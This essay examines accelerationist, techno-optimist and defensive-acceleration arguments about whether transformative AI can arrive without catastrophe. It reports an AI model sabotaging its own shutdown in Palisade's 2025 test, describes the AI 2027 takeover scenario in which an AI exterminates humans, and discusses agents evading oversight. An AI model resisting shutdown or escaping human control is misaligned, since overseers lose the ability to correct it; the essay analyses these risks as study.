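# Accelerationist and defensive-acceleration arguments that transformative AI can come soon without catastrophe

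## The positions and the terms needed to compare them

Effective accelerationism, techno-optimism and defensive acceleration are three schools of thought about technology that took shape, mostly online, in 2022 and 2023. Their best-known writers are the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. All three welcome rapid technological progress and have offered reasons why very advanced AI need not end in disaster for humanity. Buterin fits the group only in part, because he thinks AI could cause human extinction and supports slowing the most powerful kinds of it.

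This confidence is a little puzzling, because many people who expect powerful AI soon are afraid of it. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and one of two branches ends in human extinction by 2030. Fifteen months later the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The sooner a dangerous technology arrives, the less time anyone has to prepare for it. Verdon and Andreessen also expect powerful AI, or want it, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They may think it is less dangerous, think the benefits outweigh the danger, or not regard as a disaster what others call one. All three views appear in accelerationist writing, sometimes within a few lines of one another, and they need separate treatment.

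### Who holds the positions

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter. Beff Jezos told Andreessen in March 2023 that he, a user called bayeslord and a few others used to meet in the site's live audio rooms to talk about the meaning of life (transcript at diyhpl.us, 2023). He said they bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. He announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022 (Nadia Asparouhova, *Tech Strikes Back*, The New Atlantis). Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the main text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July, setting out what they called a physics-first view of life, intelligence and capitalism. Forbes later revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon, according to Studio Dirt.

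Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. He published two essays on the firm's website in 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared in June, and Fortune (2023) covered it on 6 June as an attack on a moral panic. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) followed on 16 October and presents a much broader creed about markets, energy and growth. The manifesto deliberately overlaps with e/acc. Andreessen endorses accelerationism by name, and the first two entries in his list of "patron saints" are the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

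In late November 2023, Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, answered the manifesto with a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (Fortune, 2023). It proposed d/acc, the view that people should speed up protective technologies ahead of others. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential. The essay pleased both enthusiasts and worriers. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that interviewed him about it, suggested that nothing else had ever won approving retweets from both Andreessen and an account that posts memes about AI killing everyone.

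Buterin differs from the other two in substance. In 2023 he wrote of AI, "It could literally cause human extinction" (quoted in BeInCrypto). He returned to his programme in January 2025 in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), writing that people cannot just accelerate the good but "also have to slow down the bad" (quoted in Bitcoinist). That July, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he again called slowing superintelligence good, but disputed that the scenario's extinction branch is as likely as it looks.

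### The terms, and the worry behind them

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so a system could meet it while still being bad at things people find easy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI may come years before superintelligence or only shortly before it.

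Catastrophe here means only that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Andreessen's June essay for a16z discusses five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, widen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. The first would be a catastrophe by this definition, but mass unemployment would not. Misuse counts only if someone uses AI to help build a weapon that could kill everyone. Andreessen considers Chinese dominance in AI a greater risk than all of these, but it also falls outside the definition because people would still be in charge of a world under the Chinese Communist Party.

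Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, but writers on every side use the word more loosely. For Buterin, alignment work is whatever makes AIs more likely to do good things and less likely to do bad ones. Andreessen treats "AI alignment" as a programme for policing what AI may say, and asks whose values would set the rules. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Buterin said in August 2025 that humanity is not good enough at aligning values across the globe to be sure that superintelligence would benefit everyone. Whose values should count is a real question, but it is separate from whether an AI does what its developers or users intend, since an AI could do exactly what its owner intends even if the owner intends something terrible.

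The worry these writers are answering starts from the idea that very different goals call for the same means, which the literature on AI risk calls instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI system plans ahead and picks whatever actions best serve its goal of proving as many theorems as possible. More computers and electricity would help, as would money to buy them. If someone switched the system off or rewrote its goal, it would prove fewer theorems. So the system has reason to gather resources and protect itself, and it would have the same reason if its goal were to win at chess or sell shoes.

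People use land, energy and materials that the system could use for its goal, and they might try to switch it off. The system could harm them without hating them if its goal leaves out concern for people, or includes it in a form that fails in a situation nobody foresaw. In a weak system this flaw is a nuisance that engineers fix, but a system far more capable than its overseers may be able to prevent the fix. The dark branch of AI 2027 follows this argument almost step by step. In the passage that Buterin quotes, the leading AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, comes to find the remaining humans an impediment, and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

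This argument requires that AI systems pursue goals in the relevant sense, that alignment fails, and that the misaligned system is strong enough to get its way against everyone else, including other AI systems. A critic can dispute any of these premises. Andreessen denies that AI has goals or ever will. Buterin accepts that it might, and focuses on how strong the system would be. He describes whether the leading AI can easily eliminate everyone as "a knob" that people can still turn. Verdon trusts competition to favour the better forms of intelligence, and is less concerned than the other two about whether those forms are human.

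### Three premises, and three kinds of claim

The arguments in this literature rest mainly on three premises. The selection premise is that competition, in markets or in evolution, steers AI towards good outcomes without central direction. The balance premise is that having many AI systems of similar strength prevents any one from taking over. The defence premise is that technology can make protection cheaper or more effective than attack.

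Each of these claims, if true, lowers the probability of catastrophe, so they can be called risk claims. Many accelerationist arguments instead make benefit claims. When Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he means that AI will cure diseases and prevent car crashes, and that people will die waiting for it. He may well be right, but these benefits don't make catastrophe less likely. Similarly, if a drug would save a million patients but had a one in ten chance of killing everyone on Earth, the lives saved might affect whether the risk was worth taking, but wouldn't reduce it. Anyone who proposes a long delay should still account for the harm it would cause.

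The border between benefits and defences is not perfectly sharp. Better vaccines are a benefit of AI, but they also make an engineered plague less deadly. The defence premise covers them when they serve as protection.

Then there are value claims, to the effect that the outcome others fear would not be so bad. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and that parts of the movement, Beff Jezos included, are post-humanist. Someone who would be content to see non-human minds inherit the universe can look at a future without people and feel calm about it. The calm then tells us about that person's values, and very little about how likely the future is. Human extinction remains a catastrophe in the sense defined above even if the successors are splendid. (It does not follow that the founders of e/acc expect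 extinction, or want it. A person can hold the value claim and a hopeful forecast together.)

Noah Smith, an economics writer who mostly liked the manifesto, makes a related distinction in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He separates positive techno-optimism, the belief that there is still a lot of progress to be had, from normative techno-optimism, the belief that more technology makes the world better for humanity. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, because someone could hold both beliefs firmly and still put the chance of one at one in ten. An optimist's argument bears on that question only if accepting it should change the odds one puts on catastrophe. The claim that no single AI will be strong enough to win should lower those odds if it can be shown to be true, while the claim that AI will make us rich mostly doesn't affect them.

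### Arrival date, pace and lead

Whether a premise is true may depend on timing, which can refer to when transformative AI arrives, how fast its capabilities grow after that, or how well prepared one party is relative to another. A later arrival gives people more years to prepare. Gradual growth also leaves time to respond after AI arrives, while a sudden jump does not. Relative preparation matters when harm falls on the less protected party, because defenses that would otherwise have been adequate can fail if another party builds stronger ones.

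The arrival date is the year in which transformative AI appears. The pace is how fast AI capability grows around and after that date, and very fast growth is called fast takeoff. The lead is how far the strongest AI developer or system is ahead of the next, measured in months or in capability.

Forecasters estimate the arrival date and the pace separately. According to BeInCrypto, Buterin thought in January 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was likely three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. The first figure is roughly an arrival date, and the second describes the pace. Scott Alexander is much less sure about the pace. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he considers the gap between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if given control of labs and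 factories. He puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than 2 years, 50% on less than 10, and 75% on less than 50. Knowing the exact year AGI will arrive would therefore not be enough to tell him whether to expect gradual or sudden change.

Proposals for delay often don't distinguish between transformative AI arriving later and improving more slowly once it arrives. The AI Futures Project's target of 2040 for superintelligence, for example, could be met if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and improves slowly for twelve years, or if nothing transformative happens before 2040 and superintelligence then follows within months. Buterin's remark that superintelligence in ten years is less risky than in three, and less risky still in thirty, has the same ambiguity. Either kind of delay gives people time, but only slow improvement after transformative AI arrives lets them use that AI to prepare for superintelligence.

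Pace and lead are also separate, though they interact. If capability doubles every *d* months and a rival trails by *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). In mid-2025, Buterin cited a doubling time of seven months for the length of task that AIs can carry out alone. At that pace, a seven-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead is a factor of 128. Task length is a crude proxy for power, and growth rates may change, but the significance of a lead in months still depends heavily on the pace.

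Asking whether an argument depends on timing therefore means asking three questions, and the same argument can get a different answer to each. Buterin says his case against AI 2027 grows more compelling the later AI comes. He also says defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", and someone could gain such a lead in 2027 or in 2057.

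## Effective accelerationism: why its founders do not expect catastrophe

The tenets that Beff Jezos and bayeslord published in July 2022 are, in their own words, "quickly put together point-form notes". They run from thermodynamics to settling other planets, and the reader has to supply most of the connections. The reasoning that bears on AI comes down to five steps:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures and uses up more of that energy.
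2. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are cases of this one process on different scales.
3. Variety and competition find what is useful better than top-down control does.
4. Higher intelligence helps a civilisation capture more energy, so the process will favour AI.
5. People should therefore let AI develop freely, and help it along.

The last step needs an assumption that isn't on the list, that people should want whatever the process favours. The founders say e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", but they give little reason for obeying it. One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nitrogen and phosphorus to return to the soil. The objection is fair, because people can spend their lives resisting a tendency in nature even when it is real.

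The founders could instead make a weaker claim, that resisting a tendency this strong will fail and will hand the future to whoever goes along with it. Verdon often argues this way now. Around June 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he repeated his slogan "accelerate or die", saying that people who accelerate outcompete people who don't.

### From thermodynamics to free markets

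The first step borrows from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, a proposed explanation of how lifelike order could arise in ordinary matter. The theory builds on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a result in statistical physics that applies to a system driven by an outside source of energy, such as a pond warmed by the sun. For any path the system might follow, the chance of that path divided by the chance of the same path in reverse is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the total entropy produced along the way and k is Boltzmann's constant.

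A change that produces entropy of 10 times Boltzmann's constant is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal, and a dividing bacterium produces far more entropy than that. Processes that burn a lot of energy are therefore very hard to undo. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy, but the formula compares a path only with its own reverse.

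If their conclusion is right, evolution looks like a special case of it, because living things that copy themselves burn more energy than living things that don't. Intelligence does within a lifetime what evolution does over generations. An animal that learns where the berries grow gets energy that it could not have found by instinct. Beff Jezos and bayeslord then extend the argument to companies and states, which they call meta-organisms. These compete for resources, which tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Nobody has to decide that a wasteful steelworks should close, since its customers leave for a better one. The founders call capitalism a form of intelligence in this sense. The idea is strongest without the thermodynamics. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945, without appealing to entropy, that prices gather knowledge no planner could collect.

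For the third step the founders cite Ronald Fisher, the statistician and biologist, who linked the speed of improvement in a population to its variety. In a simplified version, several designs hold shares p_i of a market and grow at rates r_i. The average growth rate r̄ then rises at a speed equal to the variance of the rates:

dr̄/dt = Σ p_i (r_i − r̄)²

Suppose half the market uses a design that grows at 2% a year and half uses one that grows at 6%. The average starts at 4% and climbs by 0.04 percentage points a year. With rates of 0% and 8% the average is the same at first, but it climbs four times as fast. If every design grows at the same rate, it doesn't climb at all. A regulator who forces everyone onto one approved design would therefore stop the improvement, even if that design were the best one around. (Whether growth of this kind keeps people safe is a further question.)

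### The case against central control

The founders also support the third step by arguing that central control works badly. A government that tries to steer AI has only partial information, because facts get lost or distorted on their way up a hierarchy. It also has to act on a chaotic system, in which small initial errors grow roughly exponentially. Regulators use simple models and tend to consider only the first or second consequence of a rule. Beff Jezos and bayeslord argue that total surveillance wouldn't fix this, because officials would still need a model that a human can understand, and no such model can capture a whole civilisation. Officials are then tempted to make society more uniform so that they can manage it, which removes the variety it needs to adapt.

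The people at the top of a hierarchy can also go bad. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2023 interview, Verdon compares this risk to a problem in quantum computing, his old field. Quantum engineers spread information over many components so that damage to a few of them doesn't destroy it. A steep hierarchy lacks this protection. Verdon's example was OpenAI, where a handful of board members had nearly brought down the company a few weeks earlier.

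Verdon doubts that a superintelligent planner would escape the limits of human planners. If 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, he says, even an AI in that job would struggle to combine everything they knew and act on it in time. He expects smaller AI systems, each working with the facts closest to it, to form a larger whole. He may be right about efficiency, but an AI could be a mediocre planner of the economy and still be strong enough to seize it, as human dictators have done with far less information.

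The information argument is also much stronger against detailed plans than against crude ones, which Verdon more or less accepts. On Manifold he said his views had moved from pure decentralisation towards a balance. He argued that because only a few bits of information reach the top, only a few bits of control should come back down. His example is the US Federal Reserve, which he describes as making one choice for the whole economy. He also told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He thinks some AI regulation might eventually make sense, but prefers none for now.

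A flat ban on training models above a certain size would be a very crude instruction too. So the problem of information can't be the main objection to a pause. What Verdon and Hsu object to is enforcement, because a ban would require control over every group with enough chips, anywhere on Earth, and so something like a world government. Verdon expects such a body to attract precisely the people who should not run it. He also thinks China and the United States would both cheat on any agreement. (He took up the question of steering AI with Buterin in April 2026, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).)

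### Land's version of the same picture

In a footnote to the tenets, the founders credit the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence to the British philosopher Nick Land, who stressed it in what they call the founding text for accelerationism. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a friendly reading of the movement, notes that the text also appears in *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings from 1987 to 2007. Verdon still calls himself "Landian" in this one respect, and says capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. He also uses a word from Land's circle, "hyperstition", for a belief that helps make itself true.

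Land did not think the process would end well for us. In *Meltdown*, an essay in the same collection, he wrote that nothing human makes it out of the near future. In his account, capital uses people for as long as it needs them while building something else.

Land and Verdon share the premise that whatever captures more energy will spread, but they can reach very different conclusions because the premise isn't specifically about people. If people make AI systems more productive, or remain the customers those systems have to please, people will spread too. If machines can one day run the mines, factories and laboratories more cheaply without us, the same premise leads to Land's conclusion. Verdon's hopeful forecast therefore needs the further assumption that people will remain useful or in charge.

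Fridman put nearly this objection to Verdon, citing Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon answered that people do the selecting, because companies keep running the models that customers find useful, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. He added that humans with AI make a powerful combination, and that it was not clear to him that pure AI would eliminate it. His claim that people do the selecting describes the present reasonably well, but the rest of his answer is a hope about the future that nothing in the thermodynamics supports.

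Some supporters of e/acc reject Land's ending. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the movement cares deeply about "creating as much human abundance as possible". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, quotes this with amusement and calls e/acc "a centrist accelerationism". The label now covers people who want AI for the sake of human prosperity and people who are open to something beyond humans, so supporters do not all share the founders' values.

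### What counts as a loss

The founders accept Land's premise but stay calm, partly because they think people will keep up with the machines and partly because they would not mind if people fell behind.

The founders' tenets explicitly treat a departure from the human form as acceptable. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that consciousness will have to move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks from itself. That is true, but it is hard to see why it should have reassured those species. The encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* quotes the founders as hoping to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms".

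They do seem to care whether these successors are conscious. A philosophical "zombie" behaves as if it had experiences but has none. To someone who values consciousness, a galaxy of zombie machines would be worthless however much energy it captured. The founders say there is no need to worry, because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". They seem to think that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale, so a zombie would be a less intelligent competitor.

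This argument has some support, because consciousness appeared in evolved animals and evolution tends to remove traits that use energy but do nothing. But that suggests at most that consciousness was useful in brains, or came along with something useful. Engineers might get the same abilities more efficiently without it, just as they achieved flight without feathers. The tenets include no measurement or experiment that would settle the question, and even a conscious successor could be cruel or miserable.

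Verdon has also become less clear about whether consciousness is what matters. In 2023 he told Fridman that consciousness is precious. In 2026 he told Hsu that suffering isn't an objective thing from the standpoint of physics, and that capturing free energy is a much better measure of progress than pleasure or pain. By that measure, it isn't obvious what would be wrong with the zombie galaxy.

The founders' low worry may depend partly on what they count as a loss, and not only on what they predict. Two people can agree about every fact and still see different chances of disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI replaces humanity, and that in three-quarters of those cases the successors are conscious and thriving. The chance of disaster is then 20% for someone who counts any replacement as a loss, but 5% for someone who is content with such successors.

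Verdon doesn't supply the numbers that this sum needs, but he does make forecasts. He told Fridman that the most likely future is one in which humans augment themselves with AI, and that markets will select systems that are reliable and do what their users want. In a statement quoted by The New Atlantis, Bayeslord declared that he never again wanted to see a tweet claiming that e/acc opposes alignment work, and called reliability engineering valuable. The statement contains no date for powerful AI and no probability of catastrophe. These remarks suggest that both founders care about what AI does to humans.

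Yet Hsu also asked Verdon what he would tell someone who felt that nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon explained the wish for humans to survive as a product of natural selection and recommended stepping outside the game to look at it impartially. He did not say that humans were unlikely to disappear. Later he said that humans who stay as they are will gradually lose fitness and die out, that others will change their genes quickly or merge with machines, and that some minds will be purely synthetic. He said he was at peace with all of these paths.

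Many people would call gradual self-modification a kind of survival, so this isn't quite a prediction of extinction, but it is far from a promise that humans will be fine. Verdon seems to rely on his forecast when he discusses the next few decades and on his values when he discusses the long run.

### What Verdon says about dates and odds

In the same interview (*Lex Fridman Podcast #407*, 29 December 2023), Fridman asked Verdon for the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans, known in slang as p(doom). "I don't have a p(doom)," Verdon answered. He thinks there are far too many possible futures to add up, that people evolved a tendency to imagine the frightening ones, and that chaos soon makes any forecast unreliable.

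These are decent reasons to distrust a figure like 37%, but not to think the risk is small, since chaos makes a forecast of safety just as unreliable. Verdon doesn't really stay agnostic, either. He judges catastrophe to be improbable without giving a number. He told Fridman that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically", and that the doom stories people tell him usually contain a step that is unphysical or highly unlikely.

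He also believes that fear of doom makes doom more likely, an example of hyperstition. On Manifold he described people so worried about dangerous viruses that they start exploring how to make them, until one leaks from a laboratory. He accuses the AI company Anthropic of something similar with cyber weapons. Worry can backfire, and he is right that people concerned about AI safety helped to start the race between the leading labs. But the effect of a fear depends on what people do about it, and it can also lead them to take precautions, as when a driver worried about the brakes gets them checked.

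Verdon's most concrete reason for calm is that today's models are stateless. He compares them to the man without a memory in the film *Memento*, because they are started up with a few notes, do a bit of work and are then shut down. People who fear AI, he says, imagine that machines share the greed and suspicion that evolution gave humans, but current models have little or no interest in their own survival. He allows that this could change, and warns that people who want to unplug the machines would then provoke a conflict.

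His own theory implies that it will change. He holds that every system that lasts does so by getting better at lasting. So AI systems that keep themselves running should come to outnumber those that don't, even if nobody sets out to build them that way. This is very close to the worry about instrumental convergence, but it starts from selection and doesn't need the AI to reason about its goals.

Verdon told Fridman that he doubted there would be a fast takeoff or a "hyperbolic singularity". In a hyperbolic singularity, capability C grows at a rate proportional to its square, dC/dt = aC². Starting from C₀, this gives C = C₀/(1 − aC₀t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(aC₀). If the rate is instead proportional to C itself, dC/dt = aC, growth is exponential and C stays finite at every date. Verdon expects exponential growth because success in AI brings in more people and money, which bring more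 success. He also thinks the physical world will slow progress. An AI trying to build microscopic robots would need many experiments or simulations that take a great deal of computing, and he had learned over nearly a decade how hard it is to engineer matter with AI.

That is a good argument against the idea that an AI could master nanotechnology overnight. It is weaker against fast takeoff in general, because a quantity that doubles every month never reaches infinity but would still leave almost no time to react.

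Verdon gave no year when Fridman asked how far away the singularity was, and in 2026 he gave Hsu no year for AGI either. He dislikes the term "AGI" because it treats human intelligence as the standard. He compares reaching AGI to crossing the edge of a black hole, which looks like a sharp boundary from a distance, though a traveller falling in would cross it smoothly. He came nearest to giving a date when he said he expects AI to close, or nearly close, the gap in energy efficiency with the human brain over the next decade. He thinks progress may level off for a while as companies run short of power for their chips, then pick up with new physics-based hardware. His company, Extropic, develops such hardware, and he admits that this makes him biased.

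It is hard to know how much of this is his settled opinion. In the 2026 recording he said he had invented the character of Beff Jezos to oppose the prevailing position, whatever his own views on safety and acceleration, so that people would have an alternative. He told Fridman that if no one were working on AI safety, he would probably be in favour of it.

### The danger he takes seriously

In 2023, however, Verdon named the concentration of AI power in very few hands as one of the biggest existential risks, especially if those hands are a mixture of government and the companies that control information. In 2026 he called a huge gap in capabilities "the greatest danger". He argues that a party with much better AI could model everyone else accurately, predict what they will do, and so control them, perhaps without their noticing. He thinks this danger is much better supported than that of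 killer machines, because the evidence for it comes from history rather than science fiction.

Permanent rule by a few humans using AI would be horrible, but it would not be a catastrophe in the sense used here. In his worst case, a world government takes over the top laboratories and builds a singleton, a single AI with no rivals, which learns to manufacture public consent and lives off the population like a parasite. This case is harder to classify because by that stage it may not be clear whether any human is in charge.

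His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, through open-source models, alternative laboratories, and personal AIs running on hardware that their users own. He wants a legal right to computing power, modelled on the right to bear arms in the US Second Amendment. He says that not everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap in computing power should be smaller.

So e/acc depends on the balance premise as well as the selection premise, and the two are in tension. Competition produces winners, and nothing in the tenets stops a winner from getting far ahead of its rivals. In 2023 Verdon could point to Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as proof that rivals to OpenAI keep appearing. By 2026 he complained that Anthropic seemed close to creating a singleton, and that its recent trouble with the US government would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI also had models comparable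 to Anthropic's Mythos.

Speeding up AI development for everyone would not obviously help, since a lead of a few months matters more when everyone moves faster. The gap Verdon fears closes only if the followers speed up more than the leader, and letting AI develop freely does not ensure that.

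## Techno-optimist manifestos: AI as a tool disciplined by markets

Verdon's hopeful forecast depends on people staying useful or staying in charge, and he gives little reason to expect either. Marc Andreessen argues that people will stay useful because a market economy always has work for them, and that they will stay in charge because AI is a tool with no more will of its own than a toaster.

He made this case in two texts. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, answers critics' fears about AI one at a time. He told the tech writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed four months later, is a long list of sentences that mostly begin "We believe", and only one short part is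 about AI. Most of the argument about catastrophe is therefore in the June essay, and most of the economics is in the manifesto.

### What the two texts assume

Andreessen assumes that AI is a tool without goals and that markets discipline whoever makes it. He writes in the manifesto that a seller whose buyers stop turning up either learns or goes out of business, so nobody has to rely on the seller's good intentions. By this reasoning, a company whose AI model deletes its customers' files will lose those customers to a company whose model doesn't. The argument depends on buyers being able to notice a danger before it hurts them.

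Andreessen also argues that markets will spread AI widely. The June essay's example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car first and used the money to build cheaper cars. Elon Musk became the richest man in the world by selling to as many people as he could, and Andreessen expects greed to lead AI companies to do the same. The manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. This argument is mainly about AI's benefits, but it also gives some support to the balance premise, because a product that everyone can buy gives its maker less of an advantage, provided the maker sells its best version.

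Andreessen thinks planners can't replace this process, because the people closest to the buyer have the knowledge that planners need. He takes the idea from Hayek but puts it more strongly, writing that the centre "knows nothing". That goes too far, since a government can easily find out how many very large data centres are in its country. Like Verdon's, his argument is much stronger against detailed plans than against crude rules.

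Andreessen also distrusts regulators because of a pattern economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, sincere Baptists had campaigned for the ban, and bootleggers got rich by selling illegal drink. Andreessen says the same thing happened after the financial crisis of 2008. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the biggest banks are now much bigger. He expects AI rules to protect the largest AI companies from start-ups in the same way, even if the people who ask for the rules are honest and right.

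This is a useful warning for anyone drafting a law, and it also applies to Andreessen. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the June essay, points out that Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds. But neither side's financial interests show how dangerous AI is.

The manifesto uses comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo, to argue that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 contracts or plan 20 menus, while a person can write one contract or plan one menu. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five contracts for every menu it plans, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the person plans menus and trades each one for, say, three contracts. The example shows that there is always a trade worth making, but not that the person can earn enough from it to live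 on.

Andreessen fully accepts only one of the five fears discussed in his June essay, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He argues that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so the police should prevent them where they can and prosecutors should deal with the rest. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence against hackers, diseases and terrorists. To counter fake videos, for example, he wants cryptographic signatures that prove which videos are real.

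The law can do little about the worst cases. Prosecution is impossible after an attack that destroys the courts, and the threat of it won't deter someone who is willing to die. Protection against misuse that could kill everyone therefore depends almost entirely on prevention, which in turn depends on the defence premise.

Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China will win. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that system. He wants Western AI to reach "absolute global dominance", including inside China, and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." He also wants plenty of competitors at home, but a decisive Western lead is hard to reconcile with a world in which many AI systems of similar strength hold one another back.

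Nearly all of this depends on AI being a tool. A court can punish a person who misuses an AI, but not an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. A company can fix what its customers complain about only if it controls its product. Beating China to superintelligence is a victory only if the winner can control the superintelligence.

### Is AI a tool without goals?

In the June essay, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive. Animals struggle to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, but AI, in his view, is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control.

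One good argument here, which Verdon also makes, is that people who imagine a hostile machine tend to give it drives that humans got from evolution. A language model never had to compete for food or mates. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to give the kinds of answers they wanted, and it isn't obvious why that should produce a wish to stay switched on. The products of 2023 also behaved like tools. A chatbot answered a question and then did nothing until somebody typed again. Andreessen also asked his opponents a fair question: what would show that they were wrong, or that danger was near?

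But the fact that AI isn't alive doesn't mean it has no goals. A chess program isn't alive and has no feelings about its pieces, but it picks moves that protect its king and will stop you from taking its queen if it can. The worry about instrumental convergence requires only a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve some end. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, another venture capitalist criticizes Andreessen's sentence about wanting and goals for packing so many questionable assumptions into so little space.

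Jacobs noticed a related problem. The essay begins by promising every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate", and a few pages later AI is just code that wants nothing. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" only describes how the tutor behaves. That seems reasonable, but then an AI could also behave ruthlessly without feeling anything. (Jacobs himself doesn't think there is any plausible way for AI to kill everyone. His complaint is that Andreessen never gives a proper reason.)

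The toaster comparison has become harder to defend since companies began selling agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. A program gives a language model an objective and some tools, such as a web browser. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or the program stops it. An agent that has to make a website load faster will try a change, measure the effect, undo the change if it didn't help and try something else. It has a goal in the same sense as the chess program. The doubling time that Buterin cited in 2025 suggests how quickly the tasks have been getting longer.

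A defender of the tool premise can correctly reply that the user still sets the overall goal, much as whoever fires a guided missile chooses its target. But the user leaves the steps to the agent. In a long task, the agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody chose, and some may be ones the user would have forbidden.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a test of this in 2025. It gave several models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. Palisade had instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. o3 did so more often when the researchers left out that instruction.

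The setting was artificial and nothing important was at stake. Training had rewarded o3 for solving problems, and the shutdown would have prevented it from solving the next one, which is a more likely explanation for the result than a desire to live. Still, the result shows that a system can obstruct its own shutdown without being alive. It also partly answers Andreessen's question about what the testable hypothesis is, because the hypothesis that a model will obstruct its shutdown would have failed this test if o3 had complied every time.

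Andreessen is enthusiastic about agents. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he imagined the programmer of the future "overseeing an org chart of bots" that number in the thousands, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. He likes agents partly because they don't get angry when asked to redo work. In his example, a human designer who makes a purple and green version will resent the wasted week if you then decide you preferred the original, whereas a bot will offer to try another twelve times.

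This is probably the best reply available to a defender of the tool premise. The system works on long tasks and shows none of an employee's resentment or ambition. This fits Andreessen's general view. According to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he sees AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" more than a replacement for people.

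Still, an agent that is endlessly patient with its boss can also take a harmful shortcut when the boss isn't looking. The org chart also makes it harder to say that people control what AI does. Suppose a programmer has 1,000 bots that each make one decision a minute. Together they make 480,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the programmer spends ten seconds checking each decision, they can check only 2,880 that day, or 0.6%. Other bots can check the rest, but then the programmer has to trust those bots.

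Andreessen was right that AI need not have human drives, but he was wrong to conclude that it can't have goals. Without that conclusion, the tool premise is a forecast that AI systems will mostly pursue the ends people give them, and that people will be able to stop the ones that don't. The forecast may be correct, but it is a claim about alignment, and making it true will take a lot of engineering work that the original premise made look pointless.

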